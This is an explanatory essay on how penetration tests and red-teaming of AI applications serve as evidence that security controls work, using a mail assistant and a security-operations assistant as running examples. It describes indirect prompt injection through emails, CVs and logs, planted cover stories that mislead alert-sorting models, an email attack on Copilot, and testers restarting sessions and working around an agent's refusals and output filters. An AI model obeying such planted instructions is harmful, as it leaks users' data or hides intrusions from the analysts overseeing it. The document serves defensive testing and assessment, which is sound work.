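# Security testing of AI systems as evidence that controls work

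## What a security test is and what it is evidence of

Security testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether its protections work. Organisations now test applications built on language models, which are AI systems that take in and produce text, and give the results to customers, auditors and regulators as evidence that the protections work. The evidence may be a specialist firm's report on an attempted break-in, the success rate of a set of attacks, or a record of the flaws the organisation found and repaired.

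Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office email that reads every incoming message, searches years of correspondence and sends replies in employees' names. Before connecting it to staff mailboxes, a prospective customer asks for proof that a stranger cannot use the assistant to steal that correspondence. The vendor sends a test report. An outside firm attacked the assistant for two weeks and found six weaknesses, which the vendor has since fixed. Another four hundred attacks failed. The report would prove that the six weaknesses existed. How much more the customer can conclude depends on what the testers tried, what the vendor let them access and what has changed since the test.

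The customer has good reason to want a record from someone other than the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, notes that public information rarely shows the conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings.

### Controls, on paper and in use

The customer is worried about the vendor's controls. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure, such as a permission limit, a filter or an approval step. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties the term *security control* to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, meaning that secrets stay secret, records stay correct and the service stays up. Evidence of control is a record that lets an outsider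 conclude that a control exists and works. The assessor is the outsider who relies on that evidence, whether an auditor, a certifier or a customer.

A control can "work" in two senses. Design effectiveness is whether it would work if people ran it as described, and operating effectiveness is whether it did work over a stated period. In a quarterly review of access rights, for example, a manager receives a list of everyone who can open the payroll system and strikes off those who have left or changed jobs. If the list omits contractors, the design is faulty, because a contractor who has left keeps a working account even if the manager carries out every review perfectly. If the list is complete but the manager skipped July's review and signed October's without reading it, the design is sound but the operation failed.

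The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, also asks whether anyone put a control into operation at all, a question that falls between design and operating effectiveness. Under GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, an agency that writes a policy but never tells the offices that must follow it has a deficiency of implementation. To judge operation, an auditor checks whether the control ran at the relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. Operation is also deficient if the reviewer lacks the necessary competence or authority. A control with a faulty design cannot operate effectively even if people run it diligently, so four signed lists are not evidence about the contractors whom the list left out.

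Suppose the mail assistant cannot send anything outside the company until an employee approves it. A tester can learn fairly quickly whether the approval step covers calendar invitations and forwarding rules as well as ordinary messages, which is a matter of design. A two-week test cannot show whether the step stayed switched on from January to June, or whether employees read what they approved. To check those things, the assessor needs logs and a sample of past approvals. Audit reports on service companies make the same distinction. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit*, a "type 1" report covers the design of controls and a "type 2" report also covers their operation.

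### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

Testing is only one way to assess a control. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (NIST SP 800-115), Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) also describe interviews and examination, which means reading policies, configurations and logs. They say testing can give a more accurate picture than examination, but it is usually narrow because time is short, and it is less likely to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. They recommend combining testing with examination.

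The quickest test is a vulnerability scan. A program compares the software versions and settings on each machine with a database of known weaknesses and lists the matches. Scanners raise many false alarms, miss weaknesses that aren't in their database and rate each weakness in isolation. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a file server that a scanner marks as a moderate risk because it transmits passwords unencrypted, although the organisation uses it as a public server with no passwords. Underestimating risk is more dangerous. Several weaknesses rated low can together let an attacker in, and a scanner does not detect the combination.

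A penetration test is an authorised attempt by skilled testers to break into a system within an agreed scope, ending in a report of findings. The testers look for combinations of weaknesses, using one small foothold to gain the next. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) explain in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that this is better evidence than a list of possible weaknesses because the test tries to establish that an adversary with stated abilities can use one of them to reach a meaningful goal.

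A red team exercise targets a whole organisation rather than a single system. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, a copy of the matching entry in NIST's catalogue of controls, includes social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines, for example by phoning the help desk to get the payroll file. Scarfone and colleagues also describe covert tests, which senior management knows about but the IT staff do not. A covert test shows what damage an adversary could do and how staff react. It is not meant to check every control or find every weakness, so a good result is weak evidence about any particular control.

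AI red-teaming borrowed its name from security, but it means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its rules. A team may do all of this by typing into a chat window, and its findings may include offensive or dangerous answers that don't affect anyone's mailbox. A customer who learns only that a vendor "red-teamed" its assistant does not know whether anyone attacked the assistant's mail permissions.

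### The stages of a conventional test

SP 800-115 divides a test into planning, execution, analysis of the findings and mitigation. During planning, the organisation and the testers agree on written rules about which systems the testers may attack, which they must leave alone, what techniques they may use and at what hours. SP 800-115 mentions a payroll database as a system an organisation might exclude as too critical. The plan also sets the testers' starting position. Testers playing an outsider get little beyond a range of network addresses, while those playing an insider usually get an ordinary employee's access. These choices make up a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. If the plan for the mail assistant gave the testers an employee's login but no way to send mail into the company from outside, it would leave out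 the attacker the customer fears most.

During execution, testers alternate between discovery and attack. They gather information about the target, pick out likely weaknesses and try to exploit them. A success often gives them new access, from which they start discovery again. They log each action with its time, tool and target, which lets the organisation tell their work from a real intruder's. Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten their settings for it and restore the old ones afterwards, so the report describes settings that are no longer in use.

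Analysis begins while the test is still running. The testers discard false alarms, sort the real weaknesses and look for root causes. One missing software patch is a small finding, but if the cause is that nobody tracks patches, other patches will be missing on machines the testers never reached.

The organisation is responsible for mitigation. It tries the fix on a copy of the system, gets the change approved, applies it and checks that it took effect. The check can be a retest, or just a document in which the responsible staff sign for what they did. Signing is cheaper, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that relying on it without technical verification is risky. They add that a retest can confirm a fix only if the testers repeat the original test exactly. A finding's remediation record is its documented history, from report through fix and retest to closure or accepted risk.

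### The parts of an AI application

The mail assistant consists of a model, which takes in text and produces more text, and an ordinary program that the developer builds around it. The program begins each exchange with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about what the application is for and how it should behave. It may add retrieved documents, such as old messages or company policies, to the text that the model processes. It may also offer tools, which are functions the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or send a message. A model that can act through tools is an agent.

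Permissions determine what the tools can access and do, such as whether they can open one employee's mailbox or everyone's, and whether they can send email or only read it. Safeguards are defences outside the model, such as a filter on incoming content or a check on outgoing actions.

When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program joins the system prompt and the request into one text and passes it to the model. The model replies with a call to the search tool. The program runs the search with the employee's permissions, adds the messages it finds to the text, and passes everything back to the model, which may write the summary or call another tool. The text now contains the developer's rules, the employee's request and whatever strangers wrote in their mail. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, attributes many security weaknesses in these applications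 to sending the model instructions and data through the same channel.

### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the target is usually the developer or the company running the application. For example, an employee might type text that makes the mail assistant reveal its system prompt or use a tool in a way the developer meant to forbid.

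A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it break its developer's rules, for example by providing dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks, and the same input can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. In either case the attacker is the user, so a vendor's low jailbreak rate is little reassurance to a customer whose users are its own trusted employees and who worries about attacks by strangers.

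In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the attack in content that the model will read, and the victim is often the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. The candidate never has access to the recruiter's system. A mail assistant is just as exposed, since anyone who knows an employee's address can send text that the model will read.

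This is why David C worries about combining outside mail with powerful tools. He endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, an assistant would have no privileged tools while it reads strangers' mail. Customers buy such assistants largely for what they can do with incoming mail, so the rule makes the assistants less useful. Vendors who do not follow it have to rely on other controls and show that those controls work.

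An indirect attack can succeed without a conventional break-in. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security staff. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human. The attacker doesn't steal a password or enter a server, so a tester who looked only for those things would have nothing to report.

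### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker failed under particular conditions. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry of computer security, because observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. The vendor's six findings are therefore stronger evidence than its four hundred failed attacks, even though the second figure looks more impressive.

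A report of a successful attack still needs to state the conditions under which it succeeded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect a strong finding to specify the vulnerable condition, what the adversary could do, the steps taken and the system's final state. They consider a claim of penetration weak if it assumes access that a real attacker would not have.

The asymmetry has an exception that matters for the mail assistant. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, he allowed that a tester can try every input when the possible inputs are finite. Some controls come close to this. If a permission check has to decide whether each of three kinds of user may take each of four actions, a tester can run all twelve cases. A tester can't do this for a filter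 that is supposed to recognise malicious mail because, as David C says of filters that block known bad phrases, there are infinite ways to reword an attack. So a clean result is much stronger evidence that the permission check works than that the filter does, although both may appear in the report as a pass.

When testers cannot try every possible attack, the value of a failed attack as evidence depends on the effort behind it. Scarfone and colleagues note that testers work to a deadline and tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt the system, while real attackers take as long as they need and use whatever works. NIST similarly says that tests of AI models may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. It also treats each result as a measurement at one moment that new attacks or changes to the model can overturn. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion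 about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Herley also argues that if no observation can show that a system is secure, the claim that a particular control is necessary can never be refuted, because refuting it would require showing that a system is secure without that control. Customers can keep asking for more controls, and no test result can justify a vendor's claim that one of them is unnecessary.

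*Guarantees in Security* (2024) likens security claims to scientific theories, which in the philosopher Karl Popper's account improve as people find counterexamples. On this view, the vendor should claim something that a tester could refute. "The assistant is secure" is too vague for that. One successful attack would refute the claim "No message from outside the company can make the assistant forward mail without an employee's approval", and four hundred failed attacks would support it to the extent that the testers knew about the approval step and were trying to get round it.

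## How testing an AI application differs from testing ordinary software

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, a post by a penetration-testing manager at the security firm, names four assumptions behind conventional security testing. A tester can state the right output for a given input, the program does the same thing every time, its logic sits in the source code, and its security boundaries are explicit. The login page in front of the mail assistant meets all four, but the model behind it meets hardly any, which changes what testers have to do and how much they can conclude from a result.

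### Instructions and data in one channel

Security specialists often explain prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, a flaw in web applications that attackers have used for nearly thirty years. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the customer types into a command that fetches that customer's orders. An attacker can type a surname, the punctuation that marks the end of the name, and then a command of their own. The database runs both commands.

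Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before the website supplies the surname. Nothing in the surname can then change that structure. If an attacker types a command into the surname field, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this separation solved the problem, not better recognition of malicious input. The separation is possible because SQL has a grammar that lets a program tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

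David C traces the difference to how a language model processes its input. A database handles instructions and data in different ways, whereas a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training a model to give the system prompt priority, or labeling a stranger's mail as data, can make attacks harder, but neither creates a separate place for data. He thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and he calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect such a fix. Allahbakhsh and colleagues, who are a little more hopeful, do not consider it impossible to separate instructions from data, but they call the separation fragile in current systems and hard to validate when an application works in several steps.

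In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) proved a limit on what defences inside the model can guarantee. A model turns every token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" becomes the same list whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, anyone who sees only one such list and guesses which kind of text it came from will be wrong at least ½ × (1 − TV) of the time. TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they produce every list equally often and 1 if they have no list in common. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser would be wrong 5% of the time. Developers and strangers share much of their vocabulary, so TV is below 1 and the error cannot reach zero.

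The overlap is certain for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume it also holds for the model's later internal states, which also reflect the surrounding text, so that part of the argument depends on the assumption. They then show that untrusted text enters the calculation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one request. Therefore, no defence that works only inside this shared calculation can guarantee that a re-encoded message never changes what the model does with its tools. A vendor could still honestly report that attacks rarely succeed. The result also does not apply where something outside the model, such as a separate rule engine, decides which tool calls to allow.

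Pant and colleagues deal only with changes of wording and encoding. They accept that the meaning of a message may influence the model, since an assistant that ignored what people's mail said would be useless. This means an attacker can still try lying to the model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), false data can mislead an agent even if the agent never follows an outsider's instructions, for example by ending up in the details it passes to a tool. Canale (2026) observed this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, where he tested models that sort security alerts in a simulated company, closing some and passing the rest to human analysts. His prompt told the models to treat every field as data. Fixed strings that read like instructions rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did, such as a command line that presented an intruder's activity as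 authorised maintenance.

A tester looking for SQL injection can read the source code, find every place where the program builds a query and check that each one uses parameters. No such inspection can show that the mail assistant is safe. The tester has to attack the model and also find out what the rest of the application would let a misled model do. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, and he recommends limiting the model's actions with ordinary program code. Testers can check that code as they would any permission check. In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send the most serious alerts to analysts without asking the model. Of 127 attacks that his detectors found, 102 reached an analyst whatever the model decided.

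### Outputs that vary from run to run

If a function should return a discount of 10 on a price of 100, a test can call the function and compare the result with 10. NVISO contrasts this with a request to summarise meeting notes, for which three bullet points and two paragraphs may both be right. A tester therefore has to check the summary against limits rather than a single correct answer. For the mail assistant, one limit might be that no summary sent to one employee contains text from another's mailbox.

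The output may also stay within the limit on one run and break it on the next. Many applications let the model choose among likely next tokens with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Canale repeated one run at temperature zero and got identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, but Gemini 4, the larger Google model in his study, still varied at that setting. A small model he trained closed 31 of 83 attack alerts in one run and 30 in another, when only the way the computer batched the work had changed.

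Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) conclude in *AVISE* that a single run is not enough to judge a model's security. Their framework for automated security tests lets the tester choose how many times to repeat a test under the same conditions, since more runs give better estimates but take more computing time. An attack that failed once may succeed on the fifth attempt, and an attack that worked may fail when the vendor tries to reproduce it. If a vendor makes a change and the attack then fails once, that is weak evidence that the change worked.

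### Models that change and faults without a line number

Many vendors rent their model from a supplier, who can replace it after the test. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes this problem for automated attack tools, whose developers cannot stop the supplier from replacing the model they built on with a newer one. The vendor of a mail assistant can be in the same position. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that the vendor's own prompts, retrieved documents, tools and permissions keep changing, and that any of these changes can alter the application's behaviour.

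Old test results can be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted hostile text in the logs that an AI security analyst reads. They compared a real model, OpenAI's now rather old gpt-4o-mini, with a simulated analyst calibrated to earlier published findings. The simulation predicted that, without defences, crude orders to disregard previous instructions would make the analyst label 92% of hostile log entries harmless. The real model labelled none of them harmless. The simulation overestimated this attack but underestimated how well a subtler one survived the defences. A test report therefore has to name the model version, and an assessor has to ask whether that version is still running.

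Flaws in an AI application are also harder to repair. On the shop's website, the tester can point to the line that pastes in the surname, and the developer can rewrite it. A misled model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from its training data, the system prompt and whatever text the application has just supplied. Adding defences can even make things worse. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, false claims of authority made an undefended analyst label 68% of hostile entries harmless. Labelling each field as untrusted data cut this to 15%, but also restricting the answer to a short list of permitted labels raised it to 33%. This rise is unlikely to be chance, given 120 hostile entries per condition and a margin of error of seven to nine points. After a repair, the tester therefore has to attack the whole application again, including with attacks that failed the first time.

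### Penetration without a break-in

Fortune (2025) reported in June that researchers at the security firm Aim had found a way to attack Microsoft's Copilot with one email. The email looked innocent but contained hidden instructions. Copilot read it in the background, searched internal files and extracted sensitive data, while concealing where the instructions had come from. The attacker didn't need a password or prior access to any machine. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" deputies and suggests that they may be a poor fit for systems whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

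A tester who looks only for break-ins would miss such an attack, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose redefining penetration of an AI-enabled system as the feasible inducement of behaviour that violates an operational objective, under an explicit threat model. A learned model must materially shape that behaviour, which can be a summary, ranking or recommendation as well as a tool call. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should preserve even under attack, and it must be specific enough to test, like the rule that the mail assistant must not forward mail without an employee's approval. Stealing a password to reach the same result still counts, as one of several possible routes.

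### The security-operations assistant

Their main example is the alert-sorting assistant that is tricked by planted text into downgrading a serious incident. It works in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts and logs, looks up outside reports on current threats, recommends how serious each incident is and can update tickets. Destructive actions need human approval. Its objective is that no high-severity incident is downgraded, closed or left out of escalation without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

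The attacker is an outsider with no credentials and no access to the assistant's prompt or model. The outsider can still write text that the assistant will read, because logs record file names, web addresses and command lines, and an intruder chooses many of these.

The testers write down what counts as failure before they start. The assistant fails if it

- lowers a high-severity incident below the threshold for escalation,
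- omits relevant signs of compromise from the analyst's summary,
- recommends closure despite evidence of an attack,
- chooses or recommends a workflow without escalation when the rules require it, or
- presents the attacker's text as authoritative grounds for lowering the severity.

The testers first do a baseline run with a known alert, a known escalation policy and no hostile text. The assistant should rate the incident as serious and recommend escalation. If it doesn't, a later downgrade would not show that the attacker caused it. They then plant hostile text where the outsider could actually put it, submit the same or an equivalent alert, and repeat this over many trials. For each trial they record the versions of the model and system prompt, the settings, the tools' permissions, the documents the assistant retrieved, its output and tool calls, and the final state of the ticket.

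Allahbakhsh and colleagues' example is hypothetical and they report no results for it, but Pandey and Bhujang tested a similar case. Their attacker also had no credentials and could only send traffic that the defender's systems would log. Their results support the second criterion in particular. When the model wrote free-text summaries without any defences, text that imitated the structure of a trusted verdict succeeded in 96% of cases, yet the model never gave an explicit "benign" label. Instead, it left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A tester who searched the output for the word "benign" would have recorded almost no failures.

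A test can also count an omission as a successful defence. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes whether a model carries out a planted instruction, handles it as part of the data, or ignores it. Ignoring the instruction and handling it as data both lower the attack success rate. But in a security log, the planted text is evidence of an intruder, so an assistant that ignores it leaves out information the analyst needs.

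The analyst's confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that human approval loses much of its value when the AI's output is the main basis for the decision. An analyst who approves a closure after reading only the assistant's summary has confirmed the attacker's version of events. Testers should therefore check what the analyst sees on screen, not only whether the approval button exists.

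### What a finding contains, and the possible outcomes

A report needs more than the finding that "the model was fooled." Allahbakhsh and colleagues list nine elements it should include at a minimum, and the table applies them to their example.

| Element | In the security-operations example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider without credentials who can influence text the assistant reads |
| Operational objective | No downgrade or closure of a serious incident without evidence and an analyst's confirmation |
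| Influence surface | The log field, ticket comment or web page that carried the text |
| Scenario | The steps from planting the text to the assistant's decision |
| Induced behaviour | A low severity rating, a misleading summary or a recommendation to close |
| Objective violation | How that behaviour kept the incident from escalation |
| Reproducibility | Number of trials, success rate, model version and test conditions |
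| Operational impact | A delayed response, which gives the intruder more time |
| Remediation guidance | The controls to change, such as the rules for downgrading |

If the assistant uses tools, the report should also include their permissions and a trace of the calls. The seriousness of a finding depends on how often the attack works, how much authority the assistant has, and whether a later control reliably stops the attack. An attack that rarely works may still be unacceptable if the assistant has a lot of authority.

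A test can end in one of five ways:

- Confirmed penetration. The outsider's text gets the serious alert downgraded, and the testers can show it happening often enough under stated conditions.
- Conditional penetration. The attack works only under particular settings, for instance when the assistant has permission to close tickets itself.
- Behavioural susceptibility. The text influences the assistant, perhaps by colouring its summary, but the alert still reaches an analyst as it should.
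- Non-security model failure. The assistant gets an alert wrong, and the testers find no feasible way for an attacker to cause the error.
- No observed penetration. None of the tested scenarios produced a violation under the stated threat model. Untested scenarios remain open.

An assessor should take particular care with conditional findings, because the customer's own settings may be the ones under which the attack works.

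### Security flaws and quality errors

This definition could be criticised for treating every bad answer as a security flaw, but a narrower one could miss the failure that the buyer of the security-operations assistant has most reason to fear. TecnetOne, a security vendor, describes a dispute over reports about Copilot in which Microsoft counted a behaviour as a vulnerability only if it clearly violated a security boundary, while researchers wanted to count any manipulation of the AI beyond its intended limits. Microsoft's rule is easier to apply, and it would cover an email that extracts internal files. But it fits the security-operations assistant badly, because the outsider sends traffic that the logging system is meant to record, and the assistant stays within its permissions when it recommends closure.

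Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as penetration only if an attacker has a feasible path and an objective is violated. An invented detail that doesn't affect escalation is therefore not penetration, and neither is a severity rating that an analyst merely disagrees with. A claim that depends on altering the model's weights fails if the attacker is an outsider who cannot access them.

The requirement works less well on errors that help an attacker who did nothing to cause them. Canale examined 46 simulated attacks in which the attacker could write to some field. Before he planted anything, the smaller of his two Google models closed 19 of them as harmless. Gemini 4 closed 4 of the 28 on which he tried it. These look like non-security failures under the five-way scheme, because no one induced them. But an intruder who learned which kinds of attack the model tends to dismiss could choose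 those, which would give the same error a feasible path. Whether it counts as a security flaw depends on what the attacker knows under the threat model. Either way, the control has let an attack through, so a report should give the baseline error rate next to the attack success rate.

Testers also need the baseline to show that the attacker caused a result. Canale compared the same cases with and without planted instructions and put the background rate at which verdicts flipped at about 10%. With instructions in every field the attacker could write to, the smaller model closed one case because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. A tester who ran only the hostile version and saw a closure could easily have blamed the wrong cause.

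The definition depends on the objective but doesn't say how to choose it. A vendor can write an objective so narrow that an attack counts only as susceptibility, or so broad that almost any attack counts as a penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues admit that objectives are partly a matter of judgement and list how to specify them as an open research problem. Writing them down before the test prevents a vendor from adjusting them to the results, but it doesn't make them the right ones. The assessor has to read the objectives before the findings and ask whether the customer would have chosen the same ones.

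### What stays conventional

An AI application still has user accounts, credentials, programming interfaces, databases and cloud settings, and attackers can exploit any of them. NVISO notes that authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits around the model remain deterministic, so ordinary testing methods still work. A tester can expect an attack that succeeds against these parts to succeed again, and a developer can usually find the fault.

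CodeWall (2026), which sells automated attack testing, reported that on 28 February 2026 its AI agent found a SQL injection flaw in the production database of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that the agent first found 22 interfaces that required no login, and that the flaw then gave it both read and write access. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak*, classes the attack as an ordinary application-security incident that happened to reach an AI system. He notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact inputs, and that McKinsey said an outside forensic investigation had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data.

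The database also held 95 system prompts, which the flaw left open to editing, according to a security director quoted in the trade publication The Stack. By editing them, an attacker could have changed how Lilli answered every employee without sending the model a hostile message. A tester who only typed into the chat window would have missed this.

An attack can also start at the model and reach a conventional flaw. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines chatbots that turn a user's question into a SQL command and run it. An outsider can ask in plain language for something harmful, and the model writes the command. Parameterised queries help little, because the model composes the command itself and there is no fixed structure to protect. In the paper's setup, the chatbot's database account could reach every table and run any kind of statement. A tester can check those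 permissions directly by logging in with that account and trying to delete a record.

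## Penetration tests of AI applications: what testers do and find

A penetration test of the mail assistant goes through the same stages as any other, from planning to repair, but the testers have more places to attack and more trouble judging how serious a finding is.

### Agreeing what to attack

A law firm that tests AI products for clients describes its method in an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. Besides the usual rules on access and forbidden actions, its team agrees on test accounts, how to escalate urgent findings, and stop conditions, which are events that end the test immediately. For the mail assistant, a stop condition might be gaining access to a real customer's mail.

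The vendor and the testers then list the assets an attacker would want, which here are the stored mail, the power to send messages in an employee's name and the credentials the assistant uses to log in to other systems. The entry points, where an outsider's text or commands can get in, are the chat box, incoming messages, attachments, calendar invitations and the programming interfaces behind the application.

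OWASP, a volunteer community that publishes free security guidance, recommends in *AI security testing* that testers set minimum coverage in advance by stating which parts of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. The report should then list every category of threat they left out, and OWASP treats each omission as a finding. An assessor should look for that list early.

Testers need at least two employee accounts to check whether the assistant will open a colleague's mailbox, and they also need an outside email address. Some vendors also give them the system prompt and the logs, which saves time, but testers have to disclose this in the report.

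Last, the two sides agree on what counts as failure. For the mail assistant, failures could include a message leaving the company without approval, text from one mailbox appearing in another employee's summary, and a new forwarding rule that no employee requested.

### The four layers of OWASP's guide

Testers can draw their cases from the AI Testing Guide, a public catalogue. OWASP (2025) published version 1 on 26 November 2025. The guide sorts the tests into four layers, and its repository lists 32 test cases. The last column of the table applies each layer to the mail assistant.

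| Layer | Test cases | Examples | A question for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on an agent's actions | Can a stranger's message make it forward mail? |
| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks, poisoned training data, working out whose records were in the training data | Could someone have tampered with the data that shaped the model? |
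| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering in the supply chain, exhaustion of resources, plug-ins that overstep their boundaries | Can a calendar plug-in read the mailbox? |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, theft of data while the system runs, consent | Does it collect more mail than it needs? |

The OWASP guide covers trustworthiness in general, so it includes tests for bias, toxic output and invented facts as well as prompt injection. A vendor that advertises a test "against the OWASP guide" may have run only some of these, so the assessor should ask which numbered test cases were run. A vendor that rents its model usually can't show testers the training data, so they can't run some of the model-layer cases, which should be listed as untested.

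### Attacking with and without the model

OWASP recommends that testers first confirm that each control works in normal use, so that they have a baseline for the controls as well as for the model.

Testers can then check many controls without involving the model. For example, a tester logs in as one employee and sends the mail-search tool a hand-written request for a colleague's mailbox. If the tool rejects the request, that protection should hold whatever an attacker gets the model to request. If only an instruction in the system prompt protects the colleague's mail, the tool will return it.

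The search index needs the same testing. OWASP recommends querying it directly with different users' credentials. If it returns a message that the user has no right to see, the test has failed, even if the model doesn't use the message, because the data has already crossed the access boundary. Testers should also delete a message, or restrict access to it, and check that the index reflects the change.

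They bring in the model only after that. To test indirect injection through stored mail, they put hostile text in a message, let the real system store and index it, and confirm that a search retrieves it. Then, if the attack fails, they can tell whether the model received the text and didn't follow it or never received it. They repeat the test with the message placed where it is less likely to be the top search result, since an attacker can't count on that position.

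Automated tools can send thousands of attacks and repeat them, which suits a system whose answers vary. People are better at steering a long conversation and at noticing when two features that are harmless separately are dangerous together. OWASP advises testing long conversations separately, because a rule that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. It also recommends testing whether the human approver can be manipulated, for example with false urgency or with so many requests that the approver stops reading them.

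According to Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 78% of security teams have seen automated tools miss flaws. Cobalt sells tests led by people, so it benefits from that finding, and the figure covers security testing in general, not AI applications specifically. It is still a reason to ask, when a test finds no flaws, how much of it was done by a tool running unattended.

### What one prompt-injection test case contains

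A single test case is often called a scenario. It consists of a task, an environment, a place where the attacker can put content, and a harmful outcome that counts as success. One for the mail assistant might look like this:

- The attacker is a stranger who can send mail to one employee and do nothing else.
- The task is an ordinary request from that employee for a summary of the morning's mail.
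- The environment has the same model version, prompt, tools, permissions and filters as the live product. The mailbox holds invented correspondence, including an account number that appears nowhere else.
- The attacker's content is the body of one incoming message, which follows the same route as real mail.
- The harmful outcome is that the account number reaches an outside address without the employee's approval.
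- A program detects success by searching the log of outgoing mail for the number.

The last item follows OWASP's advice that, when an attack tries to trigger an action, testers usually learn more by checking for the action's effects than by scanning the model's text. For example, an assistant can write an ordinary-looking summary and also send the email the attacker wanted.

Testers start with known hostile text from a public collection or a testing tool and check that it covers the main attack strategies. They tailor it to the application, which OWASP describes as creative work that requires understanding the system. They add variations, such as synonyms, different encodings and changed formatting, to see whether a filter detects more than the exact wording. Then they run every attack several times and report how often it succeeded.

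Under OWASP's procedure, testers begin by removing attacks whose risk the organisation would accept, keeping them aside in case its appetite for risk changes. A report can therefore show no failures because the vendor had already decided that certain failures were tolerable. A successful attack can also count as a pass if it sets off an alert and the response is fast enough to limit the harm. That may be reasonable for an offensive reply, but for stolen mail the assessor should ask for evidence that someone was watching the alerts and of how long they took to act.

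OWASP gives little weight to how many attack variations a filter blocks. Attackers can get tools that generate variations, so a filter that stops the simple ones mainly deters people who make no effort.

### Four failures in NVIDIA's tests

Over six months, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested AI agents by attacking them. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the exploitable ones typically shared the same four failures. Most were agents that people reach through a chat service.

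The most common failure was not restricting who could use the agent. The team found several agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so any colleague could use that person's access. The testers could often collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

The second failure was that the agent's tools could run arbitrary code. Many agents have a tool that executes any command the model writes. Developers often add a second model to judge whether a command is safe, but a coding agent has to install packages and run test programs, so the second model tends to approve those commands. An attacker who controls the package or the test program can then run their own code. Removing the command tool isn't always enough, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings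 file that another program later executes.

Third, nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections, so testers could have its machine connect back to them and then type commands into it directly, without going through the model. Where a limit did exist, they had to do everything through the agent, restarting sessions when it began to refuse and working around filters on its output. This slowed them down and made the results less reliable. These accounts are unusually good evidence that the limit works, because skilled people tried to get past it and described how it hindered them.

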